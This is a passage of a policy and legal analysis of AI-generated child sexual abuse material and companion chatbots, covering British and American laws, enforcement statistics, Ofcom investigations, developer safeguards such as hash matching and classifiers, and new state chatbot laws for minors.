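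That judge has a point, because few people in 2002 could make a virtual image that passed for a photograph. An investigator who now finds thousands of realistic images may be unable to tell which ones show a real child who needs help. Justice Clarence Thomas anticipated this problem in a separate opinion in *Free Speech Coalition*, writing that the government might have a stronger case if technology ever made the laws against real CSAM impossible to enforce.

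The dismissal did not affect the production charge, so Anderegg could still go to prison for making images that, under the ruling, he had a right to keep. This result is odd because someone who generates an image at home both makes it and possesses it.

The decision does not protect a chatbot operator, because the operator supplies images to other people. Its criminal liability is more likely to depend on what it knew, since these federal offences require a person to act knowingly and an operator may not know about a particular image its software generates.

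States have their own CSAM laws, many of which predate generative AI. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint*, published in April 2026, urges legislatures to make clear that these laws cover generated and altered material. Any such law would be subject to the First Amendment.

### Britain's offence for tools that generate CSAM

Possessing a model tuned to produce CSAM was legal in Britain, even though the images it produced were illegal, because the model itself is a file of numbers and contains no pictures. According to the factsheet, offenders had been tuning ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the tuned models.

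Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating CSAM images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the section can apply to a website as well as a downloaded model. The maximum sentence is five years. If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too.

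People who possess or supply a tool have a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what it was. Someone who was sent a tool without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. These defences do not cover making or adapting a tool. The act also protects the intelligence agencies, Ofcom, people working to prevent or investigate crime, and internet companies that unknowingly host a tool and remove it promptly once they find out.

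The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The act has no general exemption for developers, but a general-purpose image generator is not "made or adapted for use" in creating CSAM merely because someone misuses it. The offence would therefore probably not have applied to Grok's image editor. It also does not cover text-only chatbots, because the act defines the offence in terms of tools for creating images. Scotland's version also excludes tools for creating drawings.

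The act became law on 29 April 2026, but the offence in section 72 still had no start date in late July. Only certain provisions came into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and section 72 was not among them.

### What the statistics count

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and has it removed, assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos as CSAM in 2024 and 2025, according to the factsheet. It identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%. The percentage is so large because there were few such videos in 2024; it implies a starting figure of 13. The IWF confirmed 311,610 reports of CSAM of all kinds in 2025.

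These totals are in different units. An IWF "report" is a webpage, which may hold one image or many, according to DSIT's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), a British government announcement. Reports of AI-generated material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025. The image count is higher because the IWF counts each image and video separately.

A count of generated images can also include legal ones. PoliticsHome cites an IWF finding that users posted 20,000 AI-generated images on one forum in a month. In its 2023 study of that forum, the IWF selected about 11,000 of them to assess and judged just under 3,000 to be criminal. That is still a large number for one forum, but it is about a seventh of the figure people usually quote.

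In September 2025 the IWF reported finding CSAM on a chatbot service for the first time. The site offered sexual scenarios with child characters, and analysts had confirmed 17 AI-generated images on it that were realistic enough to count as photographs under British law. The finding shows that companion-style services can combine role-play with illegal images, but it doesn't establish how many do. The IWF assesses images, so its figures exclude text-only conversations.

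American figures come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports from technology companies. It recorded 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. For 2025 as a whole, NCMEC counted more than a million.

NCMEC said that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected CSAM while screening training data for its models. Other reports concern people who upload existing abuse images to a chatbot, or who ask for new ones and are refused. A company that searches more thoroughly will also report more, even if its users behave no worse. The figures are useful evidence of how much suspected material companies now find, but they don't measure how much CSAM chatbots have generated.

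### The legal risk of testing a model

A tester who asks a model for CSAM to find out whether it can produce any will have made the material if the safeguards fail. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes testing with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, as illegal in the United States. A developer can check that a filter blocks a request before the model generates anything, but this check doesn't show what the model would produce if the filter missed a request.

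British companies had the same problem. Hanson (2025), the responsible minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the law blocked companies from such testing or exposed them to significant legal risk. They therefore could not tell when safeguards failed or confirm that a fix had worked.

The Crime and Policing Act lets the government solve this through regulations. Ministers can authorise particular people or organisations to test, and give them a defence to listed offences. Ministers can also attach conditions, charge fees, withdraw an authorisation, and make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine. During the bill's passage, the minister promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" and a parliamentary vote on any regulations, as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records.

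The listed offences go beyond images to include publishing obscene material, sending indecent messages and possessing advice on abusing children. Hanson's letter gives the example of testers looking for advice on grooming techniques. An authorised tester could therefore examine a companion chatbot's text as well as its pictures. The power to make regulations has been in force since 29 June 2026, but the defence protects nobody until ministers make the regulations and authorise a tester.

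The United States appears to have no comparable federal scheme. Federal law gives a defence to someone who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them, but this hardly helps developers who need to test systematically. OpenAI has backed a New York bill that would protect responsible work to detect and reduce generated CSAM. But a state law can't prevent federal prosecution, so Congress would have to act before developers could test with confidence.

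### How developers try to prevent it

The first measure is to clean the training data. OpenAI says it removes CSAM from this data and reports what it confirms, so that its models are less likely to learn to produce it. Cleaning matters most for open-weight models, because users can run them without the developer's filters. It can't stop somebody from later training a downloaded copy on abuse images, the practice that Britain's new offence addresses.

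Most large services first check the images users upload by hash matching. Software reduces each known abuse image to a short fingerprint, or hash, and compares the hashes of new uploads with those on the list. PDQ, a Meta system mentioned in OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, gives each image a string of 256 ones and zeros. A resized or compressed copy produces nearly the same string, so the software treats two images as a match if only a few digits differ. The service can store the hashes without storing the images. Matching makes few mistakes, but it can't recognise a newly generated image because its hash isn't on the list.

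Detecting new images requires a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a picture is to be CSAM. OpenAI released one on 16 November 2026, free to approved organisations. It also indicates whether an image may be AI-generated, which could help investigators identify cases where a child may be in danger. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), applicants must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

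Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new classifier flagged an estimated 48% fewer uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200, raising the share of correct flags from 20% to 38%. Reducing false alarms puts fewer innocent users under suspicion and gives reviewers less work.

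The classifier's average detection rate does not show how much worse it performs on images of Black children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images that the test set labelled as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. It therefore missed images of Black children roughly two and a half to four times as often. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, since other developers of such classifiers release no comparable figures and may do no better.

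Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that new rules from Ofcom, the British regulator, require large platforms to use classifiers to look for previously unseen CSAM in content that users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

Companies can also restrict the characters their chatbots play. OpenAI forbids sexual role-play involving anyone under 18, including in products that other developers build on its models. A ban on characters with a stated age under 18 is easy to automate but would miss most characters who are minors, because few character descriptions on Character.AI give an age. Banning all child characters would catch more but would also remove the harmless ones that teenagers like. It makes more sense to allow child characters and block sexual or romantic content involving them,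 though the software then has to infer a character's age from context.

American law requires a company that finds apparent CSAM through these measures to report it to NCMEC, which passes reports to the police. In Britain, certain services where users share content must now report to the National Crime Agency, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*. A chatbot that only talks to users one-to-one probably falls outside that duty.

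OpenAI said in 2025 that it reported all CSAM, including requests for it, and immediately banned the accounts involved. In November 2026 it added a milder response for people who try to find abusive material through ChatGPT. It deletes the conversation, pauses the account for 24 hours, and shows a warning that explains the consequences and offers specialist help. Repeated violations can lead to a permanent ban or a report to the authorities. It is unclear which attempts now lead to a warning and which still lead to an immediate ban. The distinction matters because a warning may stop someone at an early stage who would otherwise move to a less careful service, but the police need to know about a person who is already abusing a child.

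### Does fictional text harm anyone?

Developers disagree less about images than about stories and role-play in which an adult user or the chatbot plays a fictional minor. Such text is produced without photographing a child, and it might not refer to any real child. Serious fiction has long dealt with child abuse, and some survivors write about what happened to them. Under the reasoning of *Free Speech Coalition*, a general fear that a text might encourage abuse would not justify banning it.

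Those who see harm argue that sexual content about children normalises abuse. The speaker quoted by PoliticsHome makes this argument and also rejects the idea that AI-generated abuse is victimless. She says the victims include people whose images are used, people forced to watch or copy the material, and children whom investigators miss among the generated images. Most of this is persuasive for realistic images, but only the normalisation argument applies fully to text about an invented child, and it is the hardest to prove. A 2012 report for the Danish government found no evidence that people who look at sexual drawings of children are more likely to abuse children. Critics reply that crime statistics miss undetected offences.

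Unlike a book or drawing, a chatbot can play a child who agrees to everything. This might reinforce a sexual interest in children, or it might give some people an outlet that involves no child. Neither view has much evidence from chatbots behind it, and researchers do not know which effect is more common. Role-play can also involve real children. OpenAI has seen users upload real CSAM as part of a role-play, and a user can base a character on a child they know.

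Although this dispute is unsettled, OpenAI bans sexual role-play involving minors and fictional stories that put minors in sexual situations, and it closes the accounts of users who seek them. It says it reports such users to NCMEC when apparent CSAM is involved, which suggests that text alone usually leads to a ban without a report. This distinction is sensible because a private company can refuse to write something without making it a crime, and an adult who loses access to erotic role-play with a child character loses little. The rule has to allow non-sexual stories about teenagers and let survivors describe abuse.

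The argument that no real child is involved fails when minors take part in erotic role-play as themselves. Laws against CSAM mostly cover images, and laws against grooming are written for adult offenders, so neither fits a text conversation between a minor and a chatbot.

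## The United Kingdom: the Online Safety Act and companion chatbots

British criminal law barely covers a sexual text conversation between a minor and a chatbot, but the chatbot's operator can have legal duties, mainly under the Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces. Parliament designed the act around social networks, search engines and pornography sites, so whether it applies to a companion chatbot depends on features that have little to do with the danger to a child.

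### Which chatbots the act covers

The Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot that is, or is part of, one of the three kinds of service listed in Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). User-to-user services let people share messages, images or other content with one another. Search services let people search more than one website or database. The third kind publishes pornographic images, video or audio.

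| Chatbot | Does the act apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Site where users publish characters for others to talk to, such as Character.AI | Probably | Users share content |
| General-purpose chatbot that searches the web, such as ChatGPT | Yes, at least when it searches | Search service |
| Private companion that generates pornographic images | Yes, but mainly to require age checks | Publishes pornography |
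| Private companion that reads erotica aloud | Probably, with the same limit | Pornography includes audio |
| Private companion that only writes erotica | No | Text alone does not count |
| Private companion that only writes romantic content | No | Fits none of the three descriptions |

*"Private" means that users cannot share content with one another and the chatbot does not search the web.*

Suppose a company designs one companion chatbot and offers it to each customer in a private text chat. The company has no duty under the act, even if the chatbot tells a 14-year-old who uses it every evening that it loves them. Adding a gallery where customers could post their favourite conversations would make the app a user-to-user service, although the chatbot's conversations with the 14-year-old would not change.

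The Online Safety Act requires services to keep pornography from children, but its definitions of that pornography exclude content consisting only of text. Parliament presumably did not want to put age checks on erotic novels and fan fiction. The exclusion works badly for companion chatbots, because erotic role-play is mostly text and a chatbot writes it for one particular reader. It may also exempt a reply shown on screen but not the same reply read aloud by an app's voice feature. On a user-to-user service, written erotica might still fall under a general duty to protect children from content that poses a material risk of significant harm to many of them.

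The duties also differ between the three kinds of service. A publisher of pornography must keep children from accessing it. A user-to-user service must also assess and reduce the risks from illegal content and from other material harmful to children, such as encouragement of suicide or eating disorders. Neither set of duties specifically includes romantic content or emotional dependence, so even an operator that the act fully covers has no specific duty to stop a persona from courting a 13-year-old.

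A law firm and the government have described the gap differently. *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025), by the law firm CMS, states that the act covers only chatbots that count as user-to-user or search services, but this overlooks the act's rules on pornography. *Growing up in the online world* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026), the government's response to a public consultation, says that the act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most. This is plausible because the popular general-purpose chatbots search the web. But the chatbots the act leaves out are likely to include private companions, which can be built around a romantic relationship.

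### What counts as "highly effective" age assurance

Services that publish pornography have had to check ages since 17 January 2025, and user-to-user services that allow it since that July, according to PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026). The check must be highly effective at establishing whether a particular user is a child. Ofcom judges this by four criteria:

- **Technical accuracy** is how well the method establishes age under test conditions.
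- **Robustness** is how well it works in real use, for example in poor light or when a child holds up a photograph of an adult.
- **Reliability** is whether it gives consistent results and draws on trustworthy evidence.
- **Fairness** is how far it avoids bias between groups, such as larger errors for people with darker skin.

Ofcom published these criteria without a pass mark for any of them. This lets operators adopt better methods as they appear, but makes it hard to tell in advance whether a check is good enough. NIST's laboratory test, for instance, gives a fair idea of technical accuracy but much less evidence about robustness.

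Ofcom accepts that several methods can meet the standard: matching a selfie to photo ID, facial age estimation, bank records, mobile network records, credit cards, digital identity services, and estimates based on where else someone has used their email address. An operator using one of these methods still has to show that the particular system it bought works. Facial age estimation systems, for example, performed very differently in NIST's test.

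Ofcom does not accept self-declaration or terms of service that bar minors as age checks. It also rejects payment cards that minors can have, such as debit cards, but not credit cards, which British banks issue only to adults. National Law Review lists payment cards as a rejected method without making this distinction. Luka offered Italy an additional age check for Replika that would accept any payment card, which would not be enough in Britain.

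The methods Ofcom named do not include age prediction from chats and account data. An operator could still argue that its system meets the four criteria, but that would be difficult if its error rate were similar to that of OpenAI's system, which reportedly misclassified 12% of minors as adults.

The ban on self-declaration addresses the most common way children bypass age checks, which is entering a false birth date. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites a survey by Internet Matters, a British online-safety charity, in which 32% of children said they had bypassed an age check. Among those aged 9 to 16, 13% had used a false birth date and 9% had borrowed someone else's account. Borrowed accounts are harder to stop, because the account holder may have passed a valid check. The government decided not to ban or age-restrict VPNs, partly because children also use them to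 protect their privacy.

### The investigation of joi.com

On 15 January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi Ltd, whose site joi.com offers chats with AI characters. According to Ofcom, between 100,000 and 300,000 people in the United Kingdom used the service each month in late 2025, or about 2% to 5% of its worldwide audience.

Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) describes two suspected breaches. Novi may not have had highly effective age checks to keep children from pornographic content, as section 12 of the act requires. It may also have failed to carry out and record a children's access assessment under section 36. An operator uses this assessment to determine whether children can use its service and, if so, whether many do or are likely to. Only an operator with highly effective age checks may conclude that children can't use its service.

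Ofcom is relying on section 12, which applies to user-to-user services, while companies that publish their own pornography have a separate age-check duty. Ofcom therefore seems to regard joi.com as a place where users can share content, though it did not identify the relevant feature in its announcement. If Ofcom upholds the case on that basis, operators of other companion sites with shared characters or galleries should expect the same treatment, but the decision would settle little about private companions.

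Ofcom can legally require Novi to supply information. As in its investigation of X, it must send a provisional notice and let the company reply before it decides whether there has been a breach. Ofcom followed this process in a similar case about a pornography site, *Investigation into the provider of fapello.com’s compliance*. It opened that case in November 2025, issued the provisional notice just under six months later, in May 2026, and gave the company 20 working days to respond.

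The joi.com case has taken longer than the Fapello case. Ofcom still listed it as open in June 2026 and does not appear to have announced a provisional or final decision since. The delay is not evidence of whether joi.com's provider complied with the Act. Fapello's provider had not answered Ofcom's request for information, which may have made at least part of that case simpler.

Novi, like X, faces a maximum fine of £18 million or 10% of its revenue, whichever is greater. The 10% limit applies only to companies with revenue above £180 million. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment companies or advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. Those orders may matter more than a fine when a foreign operator refuses to pay.

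Ofcom's fines have been far below the maximum. In November 2025 Ofcom (2025) fined Itai Tech £50,000 because its nudification site, Undress.cc, lacked highly effective age checks, and another £5,000 for not complying with an information request. The larger fine is about 0.3% of £18 million. Ofcom took into account that Itai Tech had blocked British visitors soon after the investigation began. A company in Novi's position could also block British visitors, though a determined teenager could still get in with a VPN.

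Later fines were larger. Ofcom fined AVS Group, a pornography company, £1 million over its age checks. In September 2026 it fined another pornography provider £700,000, plus £30,000 for not answering an information request (Ofcom, 2026). If Ofcom finds against Novi, these cases suggest a fine between tens of thousands of pounds and about £1 million, but the amount will also depend on Novi's revenue.

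The Undress.cc case also shows how narrow an age-check duty is. The site existed to make people in photographs appear naked, but Ofcom fined its operator because children could get in. A nudification site with excellent age checks would have met that duty. According to Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026), the Crime and Policing Act 2026 addresses the tool itself by making it an offence to create or supply generators of fake intimate images. In the Joi.com case, by contrast, effective age checks would address most of Ofcom's concern, because adults may lawfully use a sexual chatbot.

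### The Lords debate of March 2026

Reuters' *UK eyes rapid ban on social media for under 16s* (2026) reported in February that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, planned to close the loophole for chatbots. The government amended the Crime and Policing Bill to give a minister the power to create new duties later by regulations, rather than writing those duties into law.

Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's safety online, thought this too weak and on 18 March proposed a set of criminal offences. Under one of them, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, anyone who created or supplied a chatbot that produced certain content, including language promoting terrorism, could have faced up to five years in prison. Her proposals would also have made it an offence to supply a chatbot without assessing the risk of such content, or to release one without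 acting on the risks found.

The first part of this proposal was too broad. It covered even a single bad reply that the supplier neither knew about nor intended. Because a language model's replies vary at random, almost any chatbot might eventually produce one. The duties to assess and reduce risk were more workable, since a company can control whether it does those things. Kidron said she was willing to work with both sides of the House to improve the wording.

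Kidron's main criticism of the government's power was that it covered only illegal harms. Much of what worries parents about companion chatbots is legal even when the user is 13, including declarations of love, pressure not to leave and most written erotica. She also objected that the amendment did not define a chatbot, and that a family whose child had come to harm would still have nowhere to go for help. Ofcom has no duty to resolve individual complaints, and the police can't pursue a chatbot as they would a person.

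The minister asked Kidron for "breathing space" and replied that regulations would let the government get the details right after consulting the public, and that the Lords could still reject them. This was a fair answer to her complaint that Parliament would have no oversight, because both Houses must approve the regulations. But Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them, so members would have less influence than over a bill. The minister's answer also left the power limited to illegal content.

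Kidron was less accurate about enforcement. She told the House that Ofcom had so far issued one fine, of £55,000, which was the total it had fined Itai Tech, but by then it had also fined AVS Group £1 million. By June Ofcom had opened more than 100 investigations and issued over £4 million in fines, though none of the fines appears to have concerned a companion chatbot's conversations.

### The offence that did not become law

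Law firms give conflicting accounts of what happened to Kidron's proposal. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026 intimate image abuse and AI risks* describes a new criminal offence of developing or making available chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, and Wiggin's account is much the same. Winston Taylor goes through the act section by section and lists no such offence.

Winston Taylor is right. Section 248, the provision on chatbots in the final text of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, contains the minister's power but no offence of supplying a chatbot. The next section only requires a progress report. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), a summary from the day the bill became law, likewise describes chatbots as "set to be brought into scope" of the rules on illegal content. Wiggin's wording closely follows Kidron's amendment, so the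 two firms may have relied on an earlier version of the bill.

The act's offences for tools that generate CSAM or fake intimate images concern image generators, not companions that only write.

### The powers in the two acts

Section 248 allows the minister to amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit certain serious offences. It applies to any internet service that can generate content with AI, even if AI produces only a small part of what the service offers. It would therefore cover the private companion in the earlier example.

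Regulations could require a chatbot's operator to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, report child sexual exploitation and abuse content, and pay fees towards Ofcom's costs. They could also give Ofcom its usual powers to demand information and impose fines. In *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects the power to cover a significantly wider range of chatbots. Its scope may be narrower in practice, because the minister can exempt kinds of service, and Kidron said officials had told her they intended to narrow the definition later. The minister must report on progress by 31 December 2026 unless draft regulations reach Parliament first.

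The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 fills much of the gap that Kidron identified. Winston Taylor explains that section 70 lets the minister require internet services to keep children out, or to restrict particular features, to protect them from a risk of harm. The content does not have to be illegal. The regulations can also limit how long and at what times of day children use a service.

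This power works by restricting access, so it suits a rule that keeps minors out of an erotic mode or closes a companion app to them overnight. It is less suited to a rule about what a persona may say, such as a ban on claiming to need the user. The minister could perhaps treat a romantic persona as a "feature", but the regulations would have to define what counts as a romantic persona.

### The plans for under-18s

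The government announced its plans for chatbots in June 2026, after a consultation that drew 116,211 responses. It promised two rules in its progress statement, *Growing up in the online world* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026). Minors will not be able to use chatbots whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships. General-purpose chatbots will stay open to everyone, but users will have to prove they are over 18 before using features that enable sexually explicit interaction.

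More than eight in ten parents who answered the full consultation rated simulated romantic relationships and mature content among the riskiest things chatbots do. People who answer government consultations tend to have strong views, so this figure is better evidence of why ministers acted than of what parents in general think.

It is unclear whether the first rule covers a companion that offers romance without sex. The progress statement refers to sexual relationships, but Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said the ban would cover chatbots that primarily offer sexual or romantic role-play, according to CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026). If the rule covers only sexual relationships, an operator could remove explicit content and still sell a 14-year-old a chatbot boyfriend. Companies could also dispute a chatbot's "primary purpose", since Luka presented Replika as an aid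 to well-being and Grok's Ani is one character in a general-purpose app.

The wording of the second rule also varies. One passage of the progress statement covers features "specifically designed" to enable sexually explicit interaction, while others cover any feature that enables it. An erotica mode like the one OpenAI shelved would fall under either wording. An ordinary chat that drifts into erotic role-play might fall only under the broader one, and the operator would then have to filter replies to minors as well as put an age check in front of the erotica mode.

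In July the government added that chatbots must impose regular breaks on all users under 18. An expert panel will advise on how long and how frequent the breaks should be. Chatbots typically used for business or customer service will be exempt. The rule is aimed at excessive use and emotional attachment, so it partly answers McStay's objection that the plan to restrict romantic companions targets the lesser danger. But a break does not change the persona, and the user can resume the relationship afterwards.

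Limiting breaks to under-18s would also require operators to know which users are minors, even on general-purpose chatbots that the government has promised not to put behind an age check. Operators could rely on declared ages, predict ages from behaviour, or give everyone breaks. Giving everyone breaks would include minors who claim to be adults, but it would annoy adults. The government has not said which option it expects.

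The first regulations cover social media. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026) announced that ministers would put them before Parliament on 8 December 2026. The regulations would raise the minimum age for accounts on services such as Instagram, TikTok and X to 16 from 26 May 2027. They apply only to platforms where users can view one another's content, so they exclude private companion chatbots for much the same reason as the Online Safety Act does.

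The services will have to use highly effective checks at 16 rather than 18. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) applies the same four criteria to these checks. The criteria will be harder to meet at 16 because facial age estimation classified most 15-year-olds as 16 or older in the Australian trial, and fewer teenagers have documents for a second check.

Further regulations due by May 2027 will deal with contact from strangers, livestreaming, overnight limits for 16- and 17-year-olds, and attempts by social media companies to get round the account rules. Chatbots are not on that list. The government said in July 2026 that it would introduce its further regulations within a year, so the rules on sexual chatbots and breaks may not be introduced until July 2027. Until they take effect, a private companion that communicates only in text can legally offer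 a child the same romance or erotica as it offers an adult.

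## The United States: state laws, federal bills and free speech

Several American states have passed laws covering the private text chats that British law largely leaves out. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve states with companion chatbot laws by September 2026 in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then, and the others start in 2027. California and New York then each added a stricter law within two months. Congress does not appear to have passed a chatbot law, so what a chatbot may say to a teenager depends largely on the state.

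### California's two laws

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any chatbot that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The American law firm ZwillGen points out in *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) that this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on what its maker intended. It therefore probably covers many general-purpose chatbots.

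SB 243 gives extra protection only to users whom the operator "knows" to be minors. The operator must tell these users that they are talking to AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing "visual material of sexually explicit conduct" or directly telling the minor to engage in such conduct (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025).

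A written sex scene between two characters is neither of these, so SB 243 does not restrict most erotic role-play. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the law as preventing "sexually explicit material", which overstates its scope. Bloomberg Government's *California Senate Approves Limits on AI-Generated Sexual Content* (2026) reports that the state Senate voted 38–0 in January 2026 for a bill to extend the rule to sexually explicit material in general. SB 243 has no rule on romantic content. The word "knows" also weakens the law, because an operator that never asks about age has few duties to minors.

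The second law, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, addresses both problems. An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. An operator that excludes minors altogether mainly has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

For an app, the operator determines age from California's age signal, which passes on the age someone entered when setting up the device. If the signal can't be used, as with a chatbot in a web browser, the operator must meet the standard of the state's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the attorney general's proposed regulations under that law accept facial age estimation and identity documents but reject self-declaration. As a result, a teenager who set up a phone with a false birth date can pass as an adult in the app but would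 face a stricter check on the same company's website.

Under the final text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), an operator that admits minors must take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child". The chatbot also must not claim to have emotions, encourage a minor to rely on it for emotional support, or present a purchase as necessary to maintain the relationship. These rules cover much of what Chen and Hiniker found in companion apps.

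The sexual content rule covers only "obscene matter" and sexual abuse material, including sexual deepfakes. Much ordinary erotica would not meet the legal test for obscenity. A chatbot that courts a minor in an erotic role-play breaks the romance rule, but one that writes a minor an explicit story about two adults may break neither rule if the story is not obscene.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's protections for minors on 1 January 2027, but the new content rules do not start until 1 July. For those six months, California's companion chatbot laws will impose neither the old rule on sexual images nor the new rule on romance. The duty to determine age starts in January, so operators will have to find out which users are minors before they have to treat them differently.

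### New York's twelve features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it builds on the state's law against addictive social media feeds for minors. It covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, except tools that can't discuss anything beyond a narrow purpose, such as customer service.

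The law lists twelve "unsafe" features. An operator may offer them only if it has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a minor. The operator must therefore also withhold them from adults whose age it has not checked.

New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) gives the full list. One item covers output that is, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct, so it includes the written erotica that SB 243 leaves out. The list doesn't mention romance, but it bars a chatbot from stating or implying that it has a personal relationship with the user. Another item bars output suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or feels human emotions. *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'* (Gioino, 2026) covers the signing under a headline that says chatbots may no longer pretend to be "your kid's boyfriend", a fair reading of the last two items.

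Other items bar the chatbot from flattering the user, asking unprompted questions about their feelings, or using personal matters that the user mentioned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. Companion apps depend on this kind of memory, so a New York teenager would have to restart the relationship almost from the beginning each day.

The law also prohibits some harmless uses. A chatbot may not suggest that it is "a real or fictional individual or character that is human". Read literally, this would stop a 12-year-old from interviewing a chatbot playing Abraham Lincoln for a school project. Sepe (2026), writing for a technology trade association in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, argued that the bill's definitions were vague and subjective and would discourage useful AI for young people, and that the law should cover only children under 13. The vagueness complaint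 is fair for a word like "flattery", since companies will disagree about whether praise for a good essay counts. The age limit of 13 would have excluded most of the teenagers in the cases that led to these laws.

If the state has no age-check regulations in force when the law takes effect, an operator must check ages using a reasonable method that guards against circumvention. It may accept a user's own statement of age only when the user claims to be a minor. The operator must offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't use a government document or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

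The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a comment on an earlier draft, objects that the bill defines a protected minor by the operator's "actual knowledge" but requires the operator to check every user's age. The two standards can fit together. The operator must run a check, but it does not break the law if a proper check mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult.

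The table compares the three laws.

| | California SB 243 | California SB 1119 | New York S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the rules for minors | 1 January 2026 | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who gets the protection | Users the operator knows are minors | Minors, or everyone if the operator doesn't determine age | Minors and anyone of unchecked age |
| Sexual content | Explicit images; telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct | Obscene matter and sexual abuse material | Output that is, describes or facilitates explicit conduct |
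| Romantic content | No rule | No expressing or simulating romantic interest | No stating or implying a personal relationship |
| Penalty or damages | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Penalty per affected child of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one | Penalty of up to $25,000 per violation |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | Public prosecutors; a harmed child, or a parent on the child's behalf | State attorney general |

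If an operator negligently let its chatbot make romantic advances to 10,000 minors, and a court counted each minor as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $50 million under SB 1119 and $250 million in New York. New York's attorney general can also ask a court to order the company to give up its profits and destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

Families have more power in California, but under SB 1119 a family that sues over emotional harm must show serious emotional distress. The bill does not guarantee families $1,000, and they cannot sue merely because the operator failed to determine a child's age.

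SB 1119 also requires independent audits, the first by 1 January 2029, and operators must publish a summary of the results. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers most specialist companion services.

### Connecticut, Colorado and Georgia

Tobey and colleagues explain that Connecticut bars operators from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The state's list of these interactions is longer than other states' lists and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

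This rule can apply before a child is harmed, and an operator can't defend itself by showing that its filter usually works. But almost any chatbot is capable of a bad reply, so if Connecticut's courts read "capable" strictly, an operator could comply only by excluding minors. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would similarly have barred companions "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions with a child, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

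Most of the twelve laws protect a minor only if the operator knows, or has reason to know, the user's age. Colorado instead requires operators to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages. Based on draft regulations that Colorado's attorney general released in August 2026, Eichen and Leong expect that largely the same techniques will satisfy the Colorado and California laws.

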